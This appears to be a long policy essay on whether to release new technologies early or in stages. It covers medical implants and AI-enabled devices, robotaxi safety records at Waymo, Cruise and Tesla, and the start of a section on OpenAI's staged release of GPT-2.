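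Moving a type of device from Class II to Class I appeared to make it safer. Reports of hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71% compared with what Rogers would have expected without the change, and reports of deaths may also have fallen. Prices for procedures that used the devices fell by 32%.

Rogers' main explanation is that companies had more to fear from lawsuits. A manufacturer whose product had gone through FDA review could often use the review as a defense in court, but lost that protection when the product moved to Class I. Safety improved most among large companies, which can't easily escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. When the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that no longer had this legal protection, safety didn't improve.

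In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, questioned the paper's injury data. The FDA's database includes hospital reports from 1991, distributor and voluntary reports from 1993, and manufacturer reports only from 1996. Many of the moves to Class I happened around the same time. If manufacturers' reports added more cases for some types of device than for others, the types moved to Class I could look safer simply because the database had changed.

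Rogers' later version adjusts for use in 15 types of device, based on insurance records of how often doctors used them, and the decline remains. Rogers also argues that if companies had only reported less once the rules were relaxed, the same decline should have appeared after 2015. This is a good answer to the suspicion that companies stopped reporting, but not to Fiedler's objection. By 2015 the database had long included manufacturers' reports, so a false improvement caused by the changes of the 1990s would not have appeared again after 2015.

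Even if Rogers is right, the result applies to old, familiar products such as ventilator tubing. When the FDA relaxed the rules, safety tended to worsen for younger types of device and improve for older ones. The dividing line was about 30 years on the market for moves from Class III to Class II, and about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. These ages are rough, but the pattern makes sense because after decades of use, engineers know most of the ways a device can fail, and another review is unlikely to find a serious hidden defect. The stents Grennan and Town studied were new designs, and doctors still had a lot to learn about them.

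### Small groups and precise X-rays

Trials before sale can't show how a joint replacement will perform over 10 or 20 years, so orthopedic surgeons have looked for ways to limit the early use of new ones. In 1991 a company introduced the Capital hip in Britain as a cheap alternative to established implants. Surgeons at 95 centers put it into almost 5,000 people within six years, and 20% of the implants failed within five years. In *RSA and Registries*, Nelissen, Pijls and colleagues (2011) use the Capital hip as an example of what they want to prevent.

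Their preferred tool is radiostereometric analysis, or RSA. The surgeon places tiny metal beads in the bone around the implant, and two X-ray machines photograph the joint from different angles. By repeating the X-rays over one or two years, researchers can detect implant shifts of 0.2 to 0.3 millimeters. Ordinary X-rays are ten to twenty times less accurate.

RSA needs only 30 to 40 patients because it measures how much the implant moves in every patient, instead of waiting for a few implants to fail. An implant that keeps moving is likely to come loose years later. In one study of 158 knee components, 15 eventually loosened and had to be replaced. Those 15 had already moved more than the others after six months, when the patients had no symptoms.

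Nelissen and colleagues propose introducing a new artificial joint in four steps: laboratory tests, a two-year RSA study, larger trials at several hospitals, and general sale, with a national registry recording every operation. A company would have to pass each step before moving to the next. In 2011, the Dutch Orthopaedic Association adopted guidelines that called for RSA studies of new hip implants before any larger trial.

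RSA has led to at least one bad implant being withdrawn early. Six of the 41 ProxiLock hip stems in an RSA study kept moving, so surgeons stopped using the stem and its maker discontinued it. But researchers began an RSA study of Boneloc, a cement for fixing artificial joints in place, only after hips had started to fail in ordinary use. The study, of 29 patients, revealed the problem within six months. Loosening was up to 14 times as common with Boneloc as with conventional cement.

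Nelissen and colleagues compared knee implants in the Swedish, Australian and New Zealand registries to see whether such testing makes a difference overall. Implants with a published RSA study had 22% to 35% fewer revisions (operations to replace or repair the implant) within five years than implants without one.

Later studies followed patients for longer. *TKA implants on average have lower mean 10-year revision rates* (Hasan, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues, 2020) combined figures from seven knee registries. *Association of acetabular implants with sensitive radiographic surveillance on revision rates* (Cho, Abrahams and colleagues, 2026) combined figures on hip cups from five registries, and also counted cups that researchers had measured with a simpler X-ray method. *The long-term revision risk of RSA-tested and non-RSA-tested TKA implants* (Van der Lelij, Pijls and colleagues, 2026)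 used records of 187,743 individual knee operations in the Netherlands.

| Study | Years after surgery | Revised, tested implants | Revised, untested implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues, knees | 5 | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| | 10 | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Cho and colleagues, hip cups | 5 | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| | 10 | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Van der Lelij and colleagues, Dutch knees | 5 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| | 10 | 3.6% | 3.3% |

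The Dutch result is awkward for advocates of RSA, several of whom helped write the study. Tested knees did slightly better for the first two years, but between the seventh and tenth years their revision rate was twice that of untested knees. They also came loose more often, which is the problem RSA is supposed to predict. Matching each knee more strictly to the exact design in the RSA study didn't remove the difference.

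The Optetrak implant may be part of the explanation. Researchers published an RSA study of it in 2004, so every Dutch patient who received one counts as having a tested implant, but 9.1% of the cemented version needed revision within ten years. The original study didn't warn of a high risk, and researchers didn't agree on a threshold for dangerous movement until 2012. The Optetrak would have looked suspect by that threshold. The manufacturer had also packed plastic parts made since 2004 in bags that let in too much oxygen, which can make the plastic wear out faster. The knees that surgeons implanted therefore differed from the ones researchers had tested.

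Dutch surgeons had also been reviewing the evidence on implants together for years, so few bad designs may have been left for RSA to catch. This could be why testing seemed to help more elsewhere. But the hip results vary by country too. At ten years, Cho and colleagues found a clear advantage for tested cups in Finland and Britain, and none in Australia, the Netherlands or the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna.

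None of these comparisons can prove that testing caused the lower revision rates. Large companies can more easily afford RSA studies, and they may also make better implants. Some companies may have tested an implant, disliked the result and never published it, in which case the implant would count as untested. There is good evidence that RSA can detect a bad design, but mixed evidence that routine RSA lowers revision rates across a country.

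### The ASR hip

The Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) was a metal-on-metal hip implant from DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. One version capped the top of the thigh bone (resurfacing), and another, the ASR XL, replaced the whole joint. Australian surgeons began using the resurfacing version in 2003 and the XL in 2004. The FDA never approved the resurfacing version, which was subject to the stricter American standard, but DePuy sold the XL in the United States through the 510(k) route for products similar to those already on the market.

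The BMJ reported in 2012 that companies had been allowed to sell large metal-on-metal total hip replacements worldwide without any clinical studies of safety and effectiveness, as Deborah Cohen (2012), its investigations editor, recounts in *Where's the data, DePuy?*

The Australian joint registry was the first to notice a problem with the ASR, reporting a high revision rate in 2007 and again in the following years. Australian surgeons used it much less as a result, according to *What is happening with hip replacement?*, and in 2009 Australia became the first country to have it withdrawn.

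Other countries reacted more slowly. British surgeons began raising problems in 2008, and in 2009 the registry for England and Wales reported that surgeons had revised 7.5% of the resurfacing implants within three years. According to the timeline in *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, DePuy and the British regulator responded with advice on how to position the implant during surgery. DePuy did not recall the ASR worldwide until August 24, 2010. Cohen (2011), in *Out of joint*, attributes the delay partly to companies' power over surgeons and over the fate of their own devices.

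By then about 93,000 people had received one. British data showed that about 12% of patients with the resurfacing version and 13% of those with the total hip version needed another operation within five years, according to a report by the Parliament of Australia. The five-year rate for ordinary hip implants in Britain was about 2% to 3%.

These numbers support Malchau's claim that following 1,000 patients for three years would have given surgeons enough warning. At 7.5%, about 75 of the 1,000 would have needed another operation within three years, compared with fewer than 30 within five years for ordinary hips. A careful registry would have detected that difference. If DePuy had kept to 1,000 patients until the results were in, perhaps 120 or 130 of them would have needed another operation within five years. The same rates among 93,000 people imply that more than 11,000 would need one.

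A small RSA study might not have revealed the ASR's problems. Like other metal-on-metal hips, the ASR shed debris as it wore, and van der Lelij and colleagues note that researchers haven't linked early movement to later failure from wear. An implant can sit firmly in the bone while damaging the tissue around it. A limited release would have protected patients better if it had recorded every kind of failure and had a rule for stopping wider sales if too many occurred.

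The Australian registry warned about the ASR roughly four years after it arrived, not much later than a warning would have come under Malchau's plan. But before then surgeons elsewhere could use as many as they liked, and nobody had to stop using it after the warning.

### Surgeons who are still learning

Even a sound device can harm patients while surgeons learn to use it. In the early 2000s, American surgeons began removing cancerous prostates through small incisions, increasingly with a robot, instead of through one large opening. Parsons and colleagues (JAMA Surgery, 2014) used national hospital records to compare the two methods as the new one spread. In the mid-2000s, when its use was growing rapidly, patients who had the new operation faced about twice the risk of a preventable safety problem, such as an accidental cut or a serious infection, as those who had the old one, but the difference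 later disappeared.

Other evidence suggests that surgeons' results improve with practice. Vickers and colleagues (Lancet Oncology, 2009) studied 29 surgeons who had removed the prostates of 4,702 men by keyhole surgery. The cancer returned within five years in about 17% of patients whose surgeon had done ten such operations before, 16% of those whose surgeon had done 250, and 9% of those whose surgeon had done 750. Surgeons who had switched from open surgery had worse results than those who had started with the keyhole method, so experience with the older operation did not replace practice with the new one.

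Postponing the new operation for everyone would have done little about this, because each surgeon would still have had a first patient. Harm falls if fewer surgeons learn at once and each gets more practice. Assuming the risk declines steadily between the figures that Vickers and colleagues report, the cancer would return in about 1,275 of 7,500 patients if 750 surgeons each did ten keyhole operations, but in about 1,040 if ten surgeons each did 750.

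The real benefit of practice might be smaller, because surgeons who are good at an operation tend to attract more patients, so some of the apparent effect of practice is due to talent. Sending everyone to ten surgeons would also mean long journeys and waiting lists. Supervision and practice on simulators could bring some of the same benefit without turning patients away. A hospital could therefore limit the number of new users of a device that depends on skill, and require each to show competence before operating alone, even after the device has passed every test.

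### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Software reaches hospitals much faster than new hip implants, and companies can repair it faster. Lee and colleagues (JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices, such as programs that check scans for signs of disease, that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

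Most AI-enabled devices are cleared through the 510(k) route, so a company may not have to test one on patients before selling it. The researchers found that many of the recalled devices had no clinical validation, and suggest that this route may miss early failures. More testing before sale might have caught some of the faults, and so might releasing the software to a few hospitals first and comparing its answers with those of doctors.

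The 43% figure probably makes early failure look more typical than it is. The number of AI-enabled devices has grown quickly, and a device that the FDA authorized in late 2023 could only have had an early recall by the time the study ended. A count of recalls also doesn't measure how many patients were harmed, since some recalls require only a software update.

### Europe tightens its rules

The EU adopted a stricter medical device regulation in April 2017 and began applying it in May 2021. High-risk devices now need more clinical evidence before and after they go on sale. Companies must also get new certificates for devices they have sold for years. In 2023, the EU extended the deadlines for many of these older devices to 2027 or 2028 because it feared that hospitals would run short of them.

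Manufacturers used to get devices approved in Europe first and the United States later. Most now launch new products in the United States first, according to a study discussed in Medtech Insight's *Device Makers Are Bucking Decades-Long Trend Of Launching Products In EU*. It is harder to know how many devices Europeans have lost altogether. Much of the evidence comes from surveys asking manufacturers what they plan to withdraw, and they have an interest in making the rules look harmful. A company may also drop an old product because a better one has replaced it.

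Nobody yet knows whether the regulation has made implants safer, but the losses from delaying a device begin immediately. An implant certified in 2021 has been in use for about five years, and in Cho and colleagues' hip data the gap between tested and untested cups more than doubled between the fifth year and the tenth.

Economic research supports the regulation's testing of new devices better than its repeat reviews of familiar ones. Grennan and Town's work suggests that Europeans could gain from more trials of new devices. Rogers' findings suggest that there is much less to learn from putting a familiar product through a demanding review again. If the maker withdraws the product because a new certificate costs too much, patients lose a device whose faults doctors already understand.

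The EU is now considering faster access for some new devices. Guidance from December 2025 set out a policy for "breakthrough" devices, and a proposed change to the law would build on it (Morgan Lewis, *Breakthrough Devices Around the World*, 2026). A company could get a conditional certificate with limited clinical data if the benefit of having the device immediately outweighed the risk from the missing data, or if the company promised to collect further evidence after sale. Lawmakers may still change the proposal.

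Grennan and Town considered a similar policy, with less testing before sale and more monitoring afterwards. They estimate that the total benefit from stents would rise by 15% to 18% if doctors could learn as much from monitoring stents in ordinary use as from a trial, at no extra cost. That is more than Europe could gain from longer trials alone, but in their data European doctors had learned almost nothing from ordinary use. A conditional certificate could bring a similar gain only if hospitals record which device each patient receives and what happens afterwards, and if the regulator withdraws the certificate when the promised evidence doesn't arrive.

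## Self-driving cars: early deployment, staged permits and crash records

Self-driving cars offer a clearer test of early release than most medical products do, because a dangerous car soon crashes, while a bad hip implant can take ten years to fail. Researchers can also compare accident rates instead of raw counts, because companies know how far their self-driving cars have traveled and police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. The cars also offer a test of staged release, because some companies have expanded a few neighborhoods at a time and others have moved faster.

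### Ten percent safer or ninety

RAND's argument against waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars comes from a model, because in 2017 there was hardly any driverless traffic to study. The model estimates road deaths each year with and without self-driving cars. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model doesn't predict how fast the cars will improve or how many people will use them. The user supplies those assumptions, along with others such as how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become and whether owners can upgrade the cars they already have.

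RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It describes two of the 500 scenarios the researchers examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of travel after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Drivers then switch faster, and the cars account for 80% of travel after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

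A simplified version shows where the difference comes from. Suppose human drivers would otherwise kill 40,000 people a year for 50 years, and that adoption and safety increase steadily at the rates in RAND's two scenarios.

| | Release now at 10% safer | Release in year 20 at 90% safer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of travel in year 20 | 40% | 0% |
| Lives saved in years 1–20 | 120,000 | 0 |
| Lives saved in years 21–50 | 720,000 | 432,000 |
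| Total | 840,000 | 432,000 |

The totals are lower than RAND's because RAND assumed that Americans would drive more over time, but the ratio is almost the same. Most of the advantage of early release comes after year 20, when the cars are equally safe under both policies but more people have already switched to them under early release.

Kalra and Groves expect self-driving cars to improve faster in public use because engineers learn from more miles on more kinds of road. But even if private testing improved the cars just as quickly, waiting wouldn't save lives in the simplified model unless drivers also switched faster to the better car. If the better car reached 80% of travel in 30 years instead of 40, waiting would save lives only if engineers could get from 10% safer than human drivers to 90% safer within about five years.

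The result also depends on people being willing to use a car that drives only slightly better than they do. If few people used one, early release would save few lives and engineers would learn little from it.

A public backlash could do more damage. Imagine that a notorious crash in year three keeps the cars off the road until year 30, when they return nearly perfect. Early release would then save only about 193,000 lives, less than half as many as waiting until year 20. Still, early release would be the better bet unless the chance of such a backlash was above about 63%. Kalra told RAND that the right answer was probably somewhere between releasing cars that are just better than average and waiting for near perfection. (Her husband was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, which RAND discloses, adding that he had no influence on the work.)

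Regulators would also have trouble applying a 10% rule, because nobody can measure such a small improvement before release. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. That would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. Even for injury crashes, which are far more common than deaths, a company would need roughly 200 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement over human drivers in big American cities.

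### Permits and cities, one step at a time

California issues permits for self-driving cars in stages. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV) *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must first test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy them commercially. A separate state commission decides whether the company may charge for rides. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and the company's operations are safe. The DMV can limit how many cars the company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive.

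Few companies get past testing with a human driver. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits for that stage, down from a high of 58. Six have received permits to test without a driver, and three have received permits to deploy driverless cars.

The 50,000-mile requirement is too low to ensure that the cars are safe. In the cities where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates, human drivers are in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car with five times that crash rate would still have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The requirement may expose a very dangerous design, but otherwise regulators depend on the safety case and on what happens after release.

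Waymo adds its own stages in each city. The cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel, then without one but carrying only employees. Waymo then offers rides to members of the public on an interest list, and finally to anyone with the app. It opened its service to people on the list in Houston and Dallas in February 2026 and to everyone in August, after carrying more than 100,000 riders in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas. It adds freeway driving last. When Waymo puts its system into a new model of car, it brings back the specialist on board.

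The California DMV also expands the permitted area in steps. Until November 2025, Waymo could operate in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, and in Southern California mainly within the Los Angeles city limits. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the DMV then added the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California.

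Starting on easy streets is sensible, but the crash record from those streets is a poor guide to how self-driving cars will perform at the next stage. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that the first driverless tests in San Francisco took place in areas where human drivers crashed less often than in the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, passengers' trips took the cars into denser areas, and the expected crash rate for human drivers on the same streets rose to more than 30% above the county average. A regulator who looked only at the cars' raw crash rate could blame their driving for an increase caused by the harder streets.

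### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
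| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same counties. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other rows have no such adjustment, so it can't explain the overall result.

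The human drivers in the comparison include drunk people and people in old cars without modern safety features, which may explain part of the robotaxis' advantage. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested the effect of newer cars using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those for human drivers overall, and 90% lower than those for people driving recent models. The crash comparison also can't adjust for the time of day, and it doesn't cover snow, because none of these cities gets much. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

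The cars' rate of injury crashes was 96% below the human rate at intersections and 93% below it for crashes involving pedestrians, but only 48% below it for rear-end crashes. The smaller reduction may be because a robotaxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind, but the published figures don't separate crashes by fault.

Deaths are still too rare to judge whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, and Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. A fleet with no deaths in 271 million miles could still have a true rate as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles, by the rule of three, which is about the national average for all driving. Waymo's result for serious injuries is statistically solid, but it is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

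Waymo employees wrote most of the papers behind these figures, but the papers went through peer review, and anyone can download the crash and mileage data to check the arithmetic. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, has made its own comparison. CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports an overall reduction of 68%, with Austin as an exception, but Waymo counts 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reports another study in which the gap between robotaxis and human drivers was widest in Phoenix. Waymo's own injury figures show a smaller gap in Phoenix (71%) than in San Francisco (90%). The studies may count different kinds of crashes. All of them find that the cars crash less than people do, but they are unreliable for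 ranking cities.

The record also seems to be improving. In its first 71.1 million miles, Waymo counted 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, 71% fewer than expected for human drivers. The latest total is about 79, so roughly 45 happened in the next 200 million miles. That is less than half the earlier rate per mile and about 86% below the human rate. The difference is too large to be chance, although Waymo sometimes changes its methods. The drop fits RAND's assumption that the cars improve as they drive more.

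### Uber, Cruise and Tesla

Fatal crashes can happen even in the first stage, when a safety driver is in the car. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software repeatedly misclassified her and failed to predict her path. Uber had set the car's factory-installed emergency braking to be off whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and was alone in the car because Uber had recently reduced the crew from two people to one. Uber had sent test cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company didn't have a testing permit.

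Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through California's permit stages. In August 2023, the state allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The sequence was so unusual that more test miles would probably not have revealed the problem.

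Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to deploy its cars and to test them without a driver, and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted that it had given federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. The crash damaged public confidence in robotaxis, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024. Staged release depends on companies reporting honestly at each step, and they have the most reason to hide a fault just after a big expansion.

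Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. Within days, federal regulators were asking about apparent traffic violations, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). By July 2026, the company was reporting more than 380,000 miles without a supervisor and no "notable" incidents (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026). Tesla decides which incidents count as notable, and the distance is short enough that an average human driver in Waymo's cities would have about a one-in-four chance of covering it without an injury crash.

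Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report, says that four of them happened in driverless service at about 5 miles per hour or less, and that the two with injuries happened in faster test runs with a driver on board. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from these reports, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis.

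Far more people use Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to keep watching the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using it had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes in which airbags deployed in the company's driver-assistance data for January to September 2026, 414 of them off the highway. Both highway and city crashes had more than doubled in a year. The newsletter concludes that crashes grew faster than miles driven. But the share of miles driven in cities rose from 36% to 42%, and city driving is harder, so the overall crash rate could have risen somewhat even if the software had not become less safe.

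### Closed lanes and school buses

Waymo has issued recalls despite its low crash rate. To recall cars for a software fault, a company usually files a defect report and sends the cars an update. Waymo issued one such recall in December 2025 because its robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses with red lights flashing in Atlanta and Austin. It said it had finished installing the correction on November 17. A year later, NHTSA began checking whether the correction had worked, since most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry on the incident-tracking site The Machine Record. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The correction may still have lowered the rate of incidents, because a growing fleet passes more school buses.

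Waymo has had even more trouble on freeways. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 and issued a recall after its cars drove into closed construction zones more than a dozen times. It resumed the rides later that year. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the California DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in every city. The restriction also covers driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), but Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

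Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and one over their failure to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. The recalls cover all 4,488 Waymo vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still developing a remedy.

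The stages helped in one respect, because Waymo had left freeways until last and the DMV could bar it from them without stopping its rides on city streets. Californians kept most of the service. By contrast, the DMV had shut down all of Cruise's driverless operation. But Waymo had already gone back to an earlier stage in May, and whatever checks it made before resuming didn't prevent the same kind of failure in November.

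These incidents barely affect Waymo's published crash record, which excludes freeways and counts only collisions. But one mistake beside a school bus or a road crew could kill several people. If regulators waited for the crash rate to rise, they would learn about the danger too late, so they also need to count near misses and traffic violations. California's new rules are a step toward this, since they let police report a robotaxi's moving violations and require companies to report hard braking and system failures.

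### Updating cars in stages

A company can improve thousands of cars overnight, and it can also make them all worse. Engineers therefore often send an update to a small group of vehicles first. Sanghi (2026), in *Staged rollouts become safety evidence*, describes how this works at its best:

- Before the release, the company records which vehicles can take the update and what it might affect.
- It sends the update to a small first group, and afterwards checks which vehicles actually installed it.
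- It compares the results with limits it set in advance, such as how often the software restarts or how long it takes to process sensor data.
- If the results stay within the limits for a set time, the next group gets the update. Otherwise the company pauses, sends a correction or restores the old version.

Sanghi, an engineer who has worked on self-driving systems at several companies, gives an example of a problem that releasing updates in stages can catch. An update may work correctly but use slightly more computing power, so that cars with one type of computer occasionally lose part of their view of the road. The pattern is easier to see in a small group of cars than across a whole fleet, where the failures look random. United Nations Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates, but it doesn't require them to release updates in stages.

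As with drugs, rare harms are hard to detect in a small first group. Suppose 5% of a fleet drives 200,000 miles in a week with a new version. At Waymo's usual rate, those cars would have 0.13 injury crashes on average, or 0.27 if the update doubled the risk. The most likely number is zero in either case, so the company has to watch for more common warning signs, such as hard braking, and test directly for the behavior it wants to change. For the school bus correction, that would mean measuring how often the updated cars stop when they meet a bus with flashing lights.

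Staging an update also delays it. If the old software is dangerous and the fix is simple, each extra week leaves most of the fleet with the known fault. Sanghi recommends the slowest process for changes that affect safety, which is reasonable for new features but can be wrong for urgent repairs. A company can give itself time to test a fix by keeping its cars out of the dangerous situation until then, as Waymo did when it stopped using freeways.

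### Did going slowly make Waymo safer?

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo did not open driverless rides to the general public in the Phoenix area until 2020. Uber and Cruise tried to move faster, and both sold or closed their self-driving businesses after serious crashes. Waymo's slower pace may explain the different outcomes, but these histories alone don't establish that.

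Waymo's slow expansion and its better safety may have a common cause. A company with a rich parent can afford a slower rollout, better sensors and more engineers. A company with good safety managers will probably have safer cars and expand more carefully. Safety can also affect the pace of expansion, since regulators give more territory to companies with good records and take it away from those with bad ones. With only a handful of companies, no statistical adjustment can separate these explanations. Companies with good results may also be more likely to publish their mileage.

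Waymo's cars had driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026, the fewest of the five areas, but their injury crash rate there was already 87% below the human benchmark. Most of their driving ability evidently carried over from other cities, so a long introduction in each new city may add little to safety on ordinary streets. A few months with employees and selected riders could still help find local problems, such as unfamiliar road layouts.

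Waymo's record also makes the choice that RAND presented less stark. The company's driverless miles through June 2026 total less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. That was enough for Waymo to reduce injury crashes by about 80%, within the range that Kalra and Groves called nearly perfect, at least on city streets it had mapped. Waymo probably had to drive on public roads to get there, but it didn't have to sell an unproven car to millions of people. However, everyone outside its service areas has had to wait, and most of them still have no driverless car to ride in.

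A better comparison would use delays unrelated to safety. If a permit office backlog delayed one company by six months in some cities but not in others, researchers could compare its crashes per mile after launch between the two groups of cities. A company could also choose at random which cities get a longer trial with employees. To test an update, it could randomly assign similar cars to the old or new version and compare how they drive on the same streets. California now requires companies to report the miles their cars travel, which should let researchers compare more than one company.

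### What driver assistance already prevents

Researchers have managed this kind of comparison for simpler technology, namely driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, and blind-spot and lane-departure warnings. Automakers introduced these features gradually, often in the more expensive versions of a model first. The top version of the Acura MDX, for example, got them in the 2015 model year and the middle version in 2018, while the cheapest still had none.

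In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) used these differences to study every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018. They linked the vehicles to police reports and compared versions of the same model with and without the features, before and after they became available. The features reduced a driver's risk of any accident by 11% to 14%, and the risk of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. The estimated reduction in fatal accidents with several vehicles was small and uncertain.

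Careful drivers might choose cars with more safety features, which would make the features look better than they are. Maheshri and colleagues reply that people buy expensive versions for many other reasons, such as comfort and looks. They also found in household records that the kind of person buying these versions didn't change systematically when the features arrived. Before the purchase, crash rates among people who later bought a car with the features had followed a similar trend to those among people who never did. These checks can't rule out every difference between the groups. The study covers actual driving, so its results already include the effect of any tendency to drive more recklessly with the features.

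Maheshri and colleagues see the result as encouraging for fully self-driving cars, but the evidence is indirect because an assisted driver can still correct the system's mistakes. The result is better evidence of the harm from delaying driver assistance itself. In 2022, American vehicles were in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, for a million cars that each travel 10,000 miles a year, an 11% to 14% reduction means 3,600 to 4,600 fewer vehicles in crashes every year.

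The federal government has given automakers until the fall of 2029 to fit all new passenger cars and light trucks with automatic emergency braking. Maheshri and colleagues say that no system on the market yet meets the standard, which requires, for instance, that a car be able to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour. Automakers can keep selling their current systems in the meantime, so drivers can still have braking assistance while engineers work on a better version.

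## Staged release of AI models and software since 2019

An AI company can withdraw a model within a day if it runs the model on its own computers and sells access. It can't withdraw a model after publishing the weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can keep a copy. OpenAI has released models both ways since 2019 and has described several of its delays in detail, so much of the evidence on what those delays achieved comes from OpenAI itself.

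### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. After a few tries, it could write coherent paragraphs on familiar topics, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI published only a much smaller version, explaining in *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), many academic researchers thought the model was nothing special.

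By May, OpenAI had decided to release larger versions one at a time, so that people could examine each before the next came out. The table lists their sizes in parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 | What other developers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | Some could reproduce GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Many could train a model this good |
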